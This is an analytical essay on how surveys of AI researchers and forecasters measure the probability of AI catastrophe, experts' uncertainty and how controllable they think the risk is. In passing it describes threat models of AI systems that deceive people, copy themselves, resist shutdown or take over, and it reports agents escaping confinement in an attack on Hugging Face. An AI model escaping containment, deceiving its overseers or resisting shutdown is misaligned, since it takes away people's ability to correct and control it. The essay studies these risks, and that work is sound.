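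The data showed signs of this problem. *Cronbach's alpha* measures how far the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, and researchers often want it to be at least 0.7. Here it was 0.64, which with five questions implies an average correlation of only about 0.26 between pairs of questions. The researchers also tested whether a single underlying factor could explain the answers. The model they reported fitted well only after they allowed the answers about likelihood and impact to be related in a way that the factor did not explain. A higher alpha would not have solved the problem. People who feel in control of a disease may also tend to think it unlikely, so the questions could correlate strongly while still asking about different things.

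The mixture also makes the main finding hard to interpret. People with higher totals were less distressed, and Xiong and colleagues recommend strengthening the public's sense of control. But these people may have been less distressed because they didn't expect many infections. In that case, making people feel more in control might not help.

### Rating the kind of uncertainty

A rating of certainty measures how sure someone is, but not why they are unsure. The psychologists Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen argued in 2011 that people distinguish in everyday life between epistemic uncertainty (from missing knowledge) and aleatory uncertainty (from chance), and often see both in the same event. With Bertram Malle, they later found that people tend to say "I'm 80% sure" about something they could know, such as which of two cities is larger, and "there's an 80% chance" about something they see as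 partly random, such as a football result.

Fox, Ülkümen and their colleagues also developed a questionnaire in which people rate both kinds of uncertainty about the same event. For epistemic uncertainty, they rate, for example, how far the outcome is knowable in advance or becomes more predictable with more knowledge. For aleatory uncertainty, they rate how far it depends on chance or could turn out differently on similar occasions. Because the ratings are separate, someone can give a high score to both or to neither.

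In 2017, David Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen reported that people gave more extreme probabilities, closer to 0% or 100%, for events they saw as more knowable and less random. In one of their studies, people who saw the results of basketball games as more knowable gave more extreme forecasts, even though the teams' official rankings gave everyone much the same information about which team was stronger. A similar tendency could explain some of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates of AI risk. An expert who thinks the result depends on facts about the technology might give a probability close to 0% or 100%, while one who thinks it depends largely on accidents of politics might stay nearer the middle.

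These ratings don't replace a question about control, because how well people understand a hazard doesn't determine whether they can control it, as volcanoes and SARS show.

### Why a sense of control might go with feeling less threatened

Liang and Du (2026), in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, applied a measure of control to AI. They surveyed 548 humanities and social science students in China in February and March 2026. Ten statements, such as "Many AI-related changes affecting my learning and future career are beyond my control", measured perceived controllability, and agreement counted as less control. Another five measured how threatened the students felt, for instance by the prospect of fewer jobs.

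Liang and Du found that students who felt more in control felt somewhat less threatened, but the relationship was weak. Its coefficient was −0.135, which means that students who were one standard deviation higher on control were 0.135 standard deviations lower on threat, after allowing for the other factors in the model. Feeling that the effort of adapting to AI would not pay off was much more strongly related to threat, with a coefficient of 0.341. Adding control to a model that already included this feeling increased the share of differences in threat it explained from 41.9% to only 42.9%.

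Liang and Du describe control as a *mediator*, a step through which one thing affects another. On their account, good experiences with AI tools make students feel more in control, which makes AI seem less threatening. The indirect effect is the product of the coefficients for these two steps, 0.329 and −0.135, which is about −0.044. This is about a fifth of the total relationship between experience and threat, which was −0.218.

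But Liang and Du measured everything at the same time, in a *cross-sectional* study, so their data can't show that any of these steps is a cause. A student might read that AI will wipe out her profession, feel threatened, and then conclude she has no control over her future. Or a secure job offer might make another student feel both more in control and less threatened. Either could produce the same correlations. Liang and Du acknowledge that their design doesn't permit strict causal conclusions, although they also write that a sense of control "reduces" perceived threat.

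Researchers can learn more by changing people's control and observing what happens. In *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior*, Beisswingert, Zhang and colleagues (2015) ran experiments in which 84 German and 125 Chinese students played a computer game, predicting where an object would appear next. For one group, the program followed the players' choices less and less accurately as the game went on. Players who felt this loss of control took more risks afterwards, apparently because it made them angry. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people took fewer risks after losing control in a way they could blame on themselves.

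So the effects of losing control seem to depend on why people think they lost it. The evidence that anger played a role is weaker than the evidence that the game had an effect, because the experimenters controlled the game but not each player's anger. The experiment also measured willingness to take risks rather than estimates of risk, so it doesn't test Liang and Du's explanation directly.

The student survey is even further removed from catastrophe, because it asked students about their own studies and careers. A student who feels powerless over her job prospects might still be confident that governments can keep AI under control, and an expert who feels secure in his career might think they can't.

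### An illustrative set of questions for AI experts

Researchers could adapt parts of these designs for AI experts. The following questions are an illustration, not a tested questionnaire:

1. **Probability.** What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI systems will operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it?
2. **Interval.** Suppose you spent a year studying the best available evidence and then answered question 1 again. What range are you 80% sure would contain your new answer?
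3. **Evidence for and against.** How strongly does the evidence you know of support the claim that this will happen, and how strongly does it support the claim that it won't? Give each a number from 0 to 100, with a total of no more than 100. Whatever is left over stands for what you don't know.
4. **Residual risk.** Suppose a lottery had forced every developer of the most capable AI systems, from 2027 onwards, to get an independent inspector's approval before training a new one. What would the probability in question 1 be? What would it be if the lottery had ruled this out?
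5. **Who must act.** Which companies, governments or other organisations would have to act for this to work, and could any of them succeed alone?

The first question asks for a percentage because a slider labelled "very likely" doesn't give one. The third uses Lohn's triplet. The fourth asks people to assume that the effort takes place, as the question about life expectancy does, and adds the comparison that Brown and colleagues left out. The lottery stops experts from treating the effort as a sign that AI has turned out to be dangerous. The last question is included because people can lack personal control over a risk that a government could remove.

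An expert might answer 10% to the first question, 2–40% to the second, and 5 and 45 to the third, leaving 50 for ignorance. The same expert might answer 1% and 19% to the fourth and name the American and Chinese governments in the fifth. A minister would learn from these answers that the expert is very unsure of the 10%, expects inspections to remove most of the risk, and thinks no country can do this alone. Adding the answers into one "controllability score" would lose this information, as it did with COVID-19.

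The questions cover only one kind of effort, and an expert who thinks inspections are useless might still have great faith in a treaty. Experts might also misunderstand some of the questions. Before their main survey, Brown and colleagues interviewed six people about how they understood its questions and tested a draft on 39 others. Question 3 would need such testing most, because few experts have practice at rating the evidence for and against a claim separately.

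## What surveys of AI experts have measured

Surveys have mostly measured how probable AI researchers think a catastrophe is. A few have covered control, or how sure respondents are of their estimates, but each survey had different respondents, so it is still unclear whether researchers who give the same probability agree about how far people could prevent the catastrophe.

### The probability of extinction or disempowerment

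The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the third survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About half of them answered a general question about how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

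The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%, a great deal of disagreement that the median doesn't show. The question also covers deliberate misuse of AI as well as loss of control.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. Researchers' concern probably grew much less than this suggests, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when only a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers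 gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10% or more, the pooled median would have been below 10%.

Answers to these surveys can depend heavily on wording. In the fourth survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them would take another 56 years, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

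### A question about losing control

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for both the basic version and one that added a 100-year limit. The third version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. Its median was 10%, and its mean was also higher, at 19.4%.

These answers rate a catastrophe from people's inability to control AI as more likely than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. That can't be right, because the general category includes every catastrophe of the first kind.

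No individual researcher made this mistake, because each saw only one version. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If both sets of answers were about equally spread out, groups of this size (1,321 and 661 people) would produce such a large gap between their means less than 1% of the time. AI Impacts saw the same reversal in its 2022 survey.

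A more likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a deadly flood somewhere in North America, and another to estimate the chance of an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a flood caused by a Californian earthquake is also a flood in North America.

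It isn't clear which of the AI figures is wrong. The 10% figure may be too high because mentioning control made a vague story seem more likely than it is. Or mentioning control may have reminded researchers of a danger they overlooked when they answered the general question, in which case 5% is too low.

Some researchers may also have assumed that people would be unable to control AI, and estimated only how likely that was to end in catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that people will lose control, and a 50% chance that catastrophe would follow if they did. The researcher should answer 10%, but would answer 50% after reading the question this way. A few such answers would raise the mean.

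Neither reading shows how likely researchers think it is that people will lose control of AI, or whether they think anyone could prevent it. Grace and colleagues came a little closer with another question, which described the problem of aligning AI systems with human aims and asked how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. Of those who answered, 57% said it was harder or much harder. But they may still think the problem can be solved, and researchers who expect a solution may doubt that companies will use it.

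The fourth survey also asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Those who chose a slower pace presumably believe people can influence how AI turns out. But they may have been thinking about jobs or misinformation rather than catastrophe, and they didn't say how much difference a slower pace would make.

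### How much the researchers had thought about it

Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that AI Impacts paid people to respond. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people strongly motivated by AI risk can't account for the result.

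But this finding makes the 5% harder to interpret. The lowest category, "very little", was meant for people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject. Some of them may have made up a number on the spot, but AI Impacts didn't ask how sure people were, so those answers count as much as anyone else's.

Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She argues that they are still useful, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the surveys show this is false even if many of the answers were guesses.

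The surveys may have other biases, some in opposite directions. In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

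### Asking what worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reject AI Impacts' approach of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. They also think that a probability reveals very little about how uncertain or varied researchers' views are, and that asking for one leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

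In June and July 2024 they ran their own survey, which avoided forecasts. They invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and people could write whatever they liked. The researchers then sorted 3,718 answers into categories, placing some answers in more than one:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
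| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that the media and policymakers give that risk. The figure shows that few researchers think of extinction first, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is very unlikely. A researcher could name misinformation as the greatest worry, perhaps because it is already happening, yet put the risk of extinction at 10% and want precautions against it.

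The answers are also weak evidence about perceived controllability. Someone who wrote about alignment might have thought the problem was hopeless, or solvable but neglected. Someone who wrote "misuse" might have been confident that people would always control AI, but worried about who those people would be.

As the team points out, a single probability doesn't show how unsure each researcher is. The results they report from their own survey don't show this either, because they include no ratings of certainty. The team still concludes that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. On one question about the data that companies use to train AI, only 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. This suggests that researchers are less uncertain than the public, but the evidence is weak because the question was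 about policy.

Non-response is a bigger concern here than in the AI Impacts surveys. O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from only 4.3% of the people they invited, and they offered no payment.

### Can people always switch AI off?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about control more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field based the statements on common objections to AI safety work from interviews with 42 AI experts.

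One of the statements was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% of respondents agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the average was 2.93 for academics, 2.71 for people in industry and 1.29 for safety researchers.

Safety researchers differed strikingly from everyone else, but it seems that only seven of them answered, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7, for example). If so, none of the seven agreed with the statement. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field had attended too, so they may have influenced one another's views.

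The wording makes disagreement hard to interpret, because experts who disagree may look more pessimistic about control than they are. An expert who thinks an off switch would work 99 times out of 100 should still disagree that it *always* works. Another might think that switching off a highly capable system would be impossible, but that governments could easily stop anyone from building one.

Field concludes that experts fall into two groups, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and one that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent". Experts in the first group tend to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

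The two groups are better described as groups of opinions than of people. Field's diagram connects two opinions if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many experts also held opinions from both groups. For instance, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both.

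Despite its title, the paper doesn't report asking anyone for their p(doom), so it can't show whether experts who give the same probability disagree about control. Whether an expert agrees that people overstate the risk depends on whose estimate the expert has in mind, so that answer can't substitute for a probability. An expert who puts the risk at 10% might think that Yampolskiy overstates it and LeCun understates it.

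Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety were more confident about control. Among those who knew the term *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical of the risk because they don't know the research. But people who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to read about how to supervise it, which could also explain the difference. Field also had participants read one of four short passages, and their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts would worry more if they knew more, because a short passage conveys much less than a body of research.

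### Risk with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring avoidable risk. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds and assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years.

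The experts considered each risk in two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments take no further action on AI risk. In the other, they adopt pragmatic mitigations. For each scenario, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

"Dangerous capabilities" is one of the risks closest to loss of control. It covers systems that can, for example, deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or copy themselves. On average, the experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual, and more than 10% with mitigations. They therefore expected mitigations to reduce the risk by less than 11.5 percentage points on average, or about half at most.

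Another of the 24 risks is that AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human ones. With mitigations, the experts put every risk above 5% but only five above 10%. This wasn't one of the five, so their average for it must have been between 5% and 10%.

These are high probabilities for a five-year period, but "catastrophic" here means something much less extreme than in the AI Impacts surveys, and includes more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina, for example, caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. Even the category of dangerous capabilities is broader than loss of control, because people can also cause harm by misusing those capabilities.

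Saeri and colleagues caution that they didn't assess whether the mitigations are feasible. In the terms used for Experts A and B, they measured the risk with and without an effort to reduce it, but not the chance that anyone will make that effort. The experts also rated who is responsible for dealing with each risk, and gave the most responsibility to AI developers and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. But the experts might still doubt that these organisations will act or that they would succeed.

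Averages could also hide disagreement about how much of the risk is avoidable. Suppose half of a panel agreed with Expert A, who expects an effort to reduce the risk from 11% to 9%, and half agreed with Expert B, who expects the same effort to reduce it from 19% to 1%. The panel's average would be 15% without the effort and 5% with it, which implies an avoidable risk of 10 percentage points, even though half the panel would put it at 2 points and the other half at 18. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers may be able to check how much individual experts differed.

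The study doesn't measure how unsure the experts were of their probabilities. The range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5% is a confidence interval for the panel's average, so it would shrink if more experts took part, even if each remained just as unsure. Dividing a probability among levels of harm doesn't measure this uncertainty either, because an expert could be certain that there is exactly a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of something milder.

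However, the levels of harm let experts express a kind of control that a simple probability of catastrophe misses. If they thought mitigations would turn a severe accident into a minor one, they could move probability from a higher level of harm to a lower one. They did expect mitigations to make the harm less severe.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Existential risk from AI survey results*, with answers from 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. One question addressed avoidable risk by asking how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20%. A second question gave the cause as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

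For the question about research, respondents estimate the chance of a catastrophe that more work would have prevented. This chance equals the overall probability minus the residual risk, as long as the extra work never causes a catastrophe. The question would clearly distinguish Experts A and B, who both put the overall risk at 10%, because A would answer 1% and B would answer 9%. But it covers only technical research, and the answers are probably higher than those AI researchers in general would give, because people who think such research is hopeless or unnecessary seldom make a career of it.

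### How sure people are of their answers

Surveys rarely ask how firmly people hold their estimates. Some use words like "plausible", which usually mix uncertainty with likelihood. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% said it was very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% said it was somewhat plausible. Some of them may have meant that this was likely, and others only that they knew of nothing to rule it out. The second meaning is much closer to Lohn's use of the word.

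The Cybernews survey has the advantage that researchers answered it after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, whereas AI Impacts, Field, and Saeri and colleagues collected their answers before the attack. But only 103 people took part, and it isn't clear how well they represent AI researchers, so the survey can't show whether the attack changed expert opinion.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured people's confidence separately from their probability estimates. In March 2026 they surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after it. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges for extinction or severe disempowerment, then rated their confidence in that answer from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm and unchangeable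 view).

Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and average confidence was 2.72. About an hour later, the median was in the 60–80% range and average confidence had risen to 3.02. Of the 89 people, 35 had moved to a different range, nearly all to a higher one. Many of the original estimates were therefore not very resilient, which fits the moderate confidence ratings.

People can also become more confident without getting any closer to the truth. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave the talk. His interviewer raised counterarguments, but the audience spent an hour hearing mainly his case. The results don't show whether they learned something that justified their higher confidence or just found him persuasive.

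Kestin and Soares based their probability question on the one from AI Impacts but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes the answer a conditional forecast, close to the risk without a control effort. Expert B would answer about 19% instead of 10%, while Expert A would answer 11%. The added assumption could therefore explain some of the gap between the audience's 50% and the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, but most of the gap probably comes from who attends an event with that title.

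Nobody in the audience had to estimate the risk if governments did intervene, so the study doesn't show how much of the risk they thought was avoidable. It also isn't a survey of experts, since only 10 of the 89 rated their own knowledge of the arguments as "expert level". Two of these ten lowered their estimate after the talk and none raised it, but ten people are too few to draw conclusions from.

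Kauk collected both probabilities and a measure of uncertainty on a larger scale, but from AI models. In November 2026 he put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Each gave a probability, a 90% confidence range for that probability, and the most likely cause from a list of four. The median probability was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among AI researchers.

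The models' answers are far from independent. The models learned from many of the same texts, which probably included reports of the AI Impacts surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The narrow spread of their answers therefore isn't evidence that the risk is about 10%.

The study is more useful as an example of how to ask the questions. When Kauk set models to reason for longer, the probabilities they gave barely changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points between the medium and highest settings. A survey that collected only probabilities would not have detected this rise.

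In 88% of answers to Kauk's question about causes, the models chose "rogue AI", which the prompt explained as the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than people. This doesn't measure how controllable the models think the risk is, because the most likely cause of a disaster can also be the easiest to prevent. For example, worn brakes might be the most likely cause of an accident in an old car, but a garage could replace them in an afternoon.

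### Which study asked what

None of these studies asked the same AI experts for a probability, for how unsure they were of it, and for how far people could control the outcome:

| Study | Who answered | Probability | Uncertainty about the probability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | Yes | No | Only the difficulty of alignment |
| AI Impacts' 2024 survey, as Portfolio reports it | 1,580 AI researchers | Yes | None reported | Only the preferred pace of development |
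| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | None reported | None reported | Only as a possible worry |
| Field | 111 AI experts | None reported | None reported | Whether people can always turn AI off |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Yes, in two scenarios | No | Yes, from the difference between the scenarios |
| *Existential risk from AI survey results* | 44 people working on AI risk | Yes | No | Partly, through the question about safety research |
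| Cybernews, as Playtech reports it | 103 AI researchers | In words only | None reported | None reported |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 members of an audience | Yes, if companies are unimpeded | Yes, on a five-point scale | No |
| Kauk | 241 language models | Yes | Yes, as a 90% range | No, only the most likely cause |

Combining results from different surveys cannot fill the gaps. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and in Field's survey 35% thought people could always turn AI off. Even if both figures were exactly right for all AI researchers, the share who hold both views could be anything from 0% to 35%. Researchers who hold both presumably expect people to misuse AI or to turn it off too late.

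Interviews can show how one person's views fit together. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, so he evidently thinks at least some of the risk is avoidable. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50%. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could simply stop on their own, so his high estimate doesn't seem to come from a belief that nobody can do anything.

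These 12 people aren't representative of AI researchers in general, because Palisade found them through its own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Researchers would have to ask a large sample all the questions to learn how common such combinations of views are.

In its next survey, AI Impacts could ask the same researchers how likely loss of control of advanced AI is, how uncertain they are and how controllable they think the risk is, but it would have to change how it assigns questions. To fit more questions in, it shows most of them to a random 5–50% of respondents. If it gave each of these three questions independently to a random quarter of 1,600 researchers, about 400 people would answer each one, but only about 25 would answer all three.

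## Which premises divide experts who disagree

Experts who give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe may disagree about how the technology will develop, how far people can control it, or both. To find out which, researchers have brought opponents together to argue, and have analysed arguments that experts had already made in public.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics who had all, in an earlier tournament, put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were *superforecasters* (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). The other eleven were concerned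 about AI and were either safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The institute expected them to put the risk above 10%.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy intact would be a loss of control, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe.

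The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. They debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's views. Their estimates of the risk barely converged:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
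| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Persuasion accounts for even less of the change than the medians suggest. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. In the terms used for Experts A and B, these participants had raised their estimate of the chance of a control effort. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which lowers the answer to the main question but doesn't suggest that the participant was more confident in control.

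Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the two sides. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as that side did itself, although some participants still felt misunderstood. Adversarial collaborations also often leave people unconvinced. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported a change in beliefs, while 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

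### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Nearly all the questions they chose would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each one by its *value of information*, which measures how much a person can expect to learn from the answer, given how likely each answer is.

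Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She will raise her estimate to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. On the institute's scale, finding out whether it does is worth about 2% as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The questions that scored highest for the concerned group were about this informative.

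Each group's best question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Learning from a trusted colleague's change of mind is reasonable, but such a question doesn't identify the evidence that would cause it.

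For concerned participants, the other top questions were whether researchers would find a solution to alignment and whether major powers would go to war. For sceptics, they were whether anyone would develop technologies capable of killing everyone and whether an AI system would interfere in an election on its own initiative. Whether the US government would require testing before deployment made no difference to the median person in either group.

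The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%.

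If evaluators reached that conclusion, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22% and calculated an expected gap of about 21.5 points, roughly 5% smaller than before.

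Even this small convergence depends on how the researchers combined the two probabilities. With Yael's own probability of 31.5% for the finding, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction. The gap shrinks only because the combined probability is lower than hers.

OpenAI's agents escaped confinement in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI was able to stop them. The attack therefore doesn't settle the question, which requires that AI systems can avoid being shut down.

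Several concerned participants said that if evaluators did find these abilities, they would be less worried, or at least no more worried, because the finding would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities or might prompt governments to act. James, a sceptic, expected it to make people work harder on alignment and guardrails. A forecast that depends on the finding therefore reflects judgements about both how dangerous AI has turned out to be and how well people will respond.

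### Disputes about knowledge and disputes about control

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disputes behind the gap. The groups disagreed about when AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced system, and how well society will respond to the danger.

Only the dispute over society's response is directly about control. The others are mostly about things nobody knows yet, but they also affect how much control is possible. If AI improves slowly, for example, people have more time to find and fix problems.

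Participants disagreed about whether control would work and whether anyone would make the effort. James thought that AI experts underestimated "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails", which is nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's demand for complete certainty. Teshi, who was concerned, called the leading AI laboratories reckless and said they were neglecting even straightforward safety measures. Other concerned participants thought alignment was a hard technical problem that even careful companies might fail to solve.

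The forecasts for particular events give a rough idea of how much each group expected from control. The table shows the median probability of catastrophe if each event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't:

| Event | Concerned, if it happens and if not | Sceptics, if it happens and if not |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 18% and 27.8% | 0.10% and 0.14% |
| An international AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17% and 22.2% | 0.10% and 0.12% |
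| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% and 21.8% | 0.09% and 0.10% |
| A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 2% and 23.8% | 0.10% and 0.10% |

With regulation, the concerned group's median is nearly 10 percentage points lower and the sceptics' is only 0.04 points lower. But the proportional reductions are similar, at about 35% and 29%. The groups may therefore disagree much more about the size of the risk than about the share of it that regulation could remove.

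The concerned group and the sceptics don't agree on every premise. The concerned group's estimate of the risk is 59% lower if there is a pause, but the sceptics' is only 10% lower. If alignment is solved, the concerned group's estimate is 92% lower and the sceptics' is unchanged. Someone would have little reason to react to that news if they already expected researchers to solve alignment, or doubted that even a misaligned system could kill everyone.

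These comparisons are fragile because each group had only eleven people, the two medians in a pair may come from different people, and the sceptics' figures are so small that rounding could change the proportions considerably. The forecasts also don't measure what each event would cause. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took into account what the event would reveal about the world. For example, governments might regulate AI because it had turned out to be dangerous.

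### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These outcomes were human extinction caused by AI, a misaligned AI halving the population, and AI reducing human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median forecast was 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants.

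This question covered a longer period and milder outcomes, so the answers don't show which change closed the gap. The exact definition of catastrophe seems to explain only a little of the original disagreement. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

Timing probably matters more. Concerned and sceptical participants both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics tended to think that people would keep AI safely under control for a long time, but many didn't expect this to last forever. An estimate of the risk before 2100 can't distinguish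 experts who expect permanent control from those who expect it only for the next few generations.

Many sceptics also found their own estimates worryingly high. One of them said that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk".

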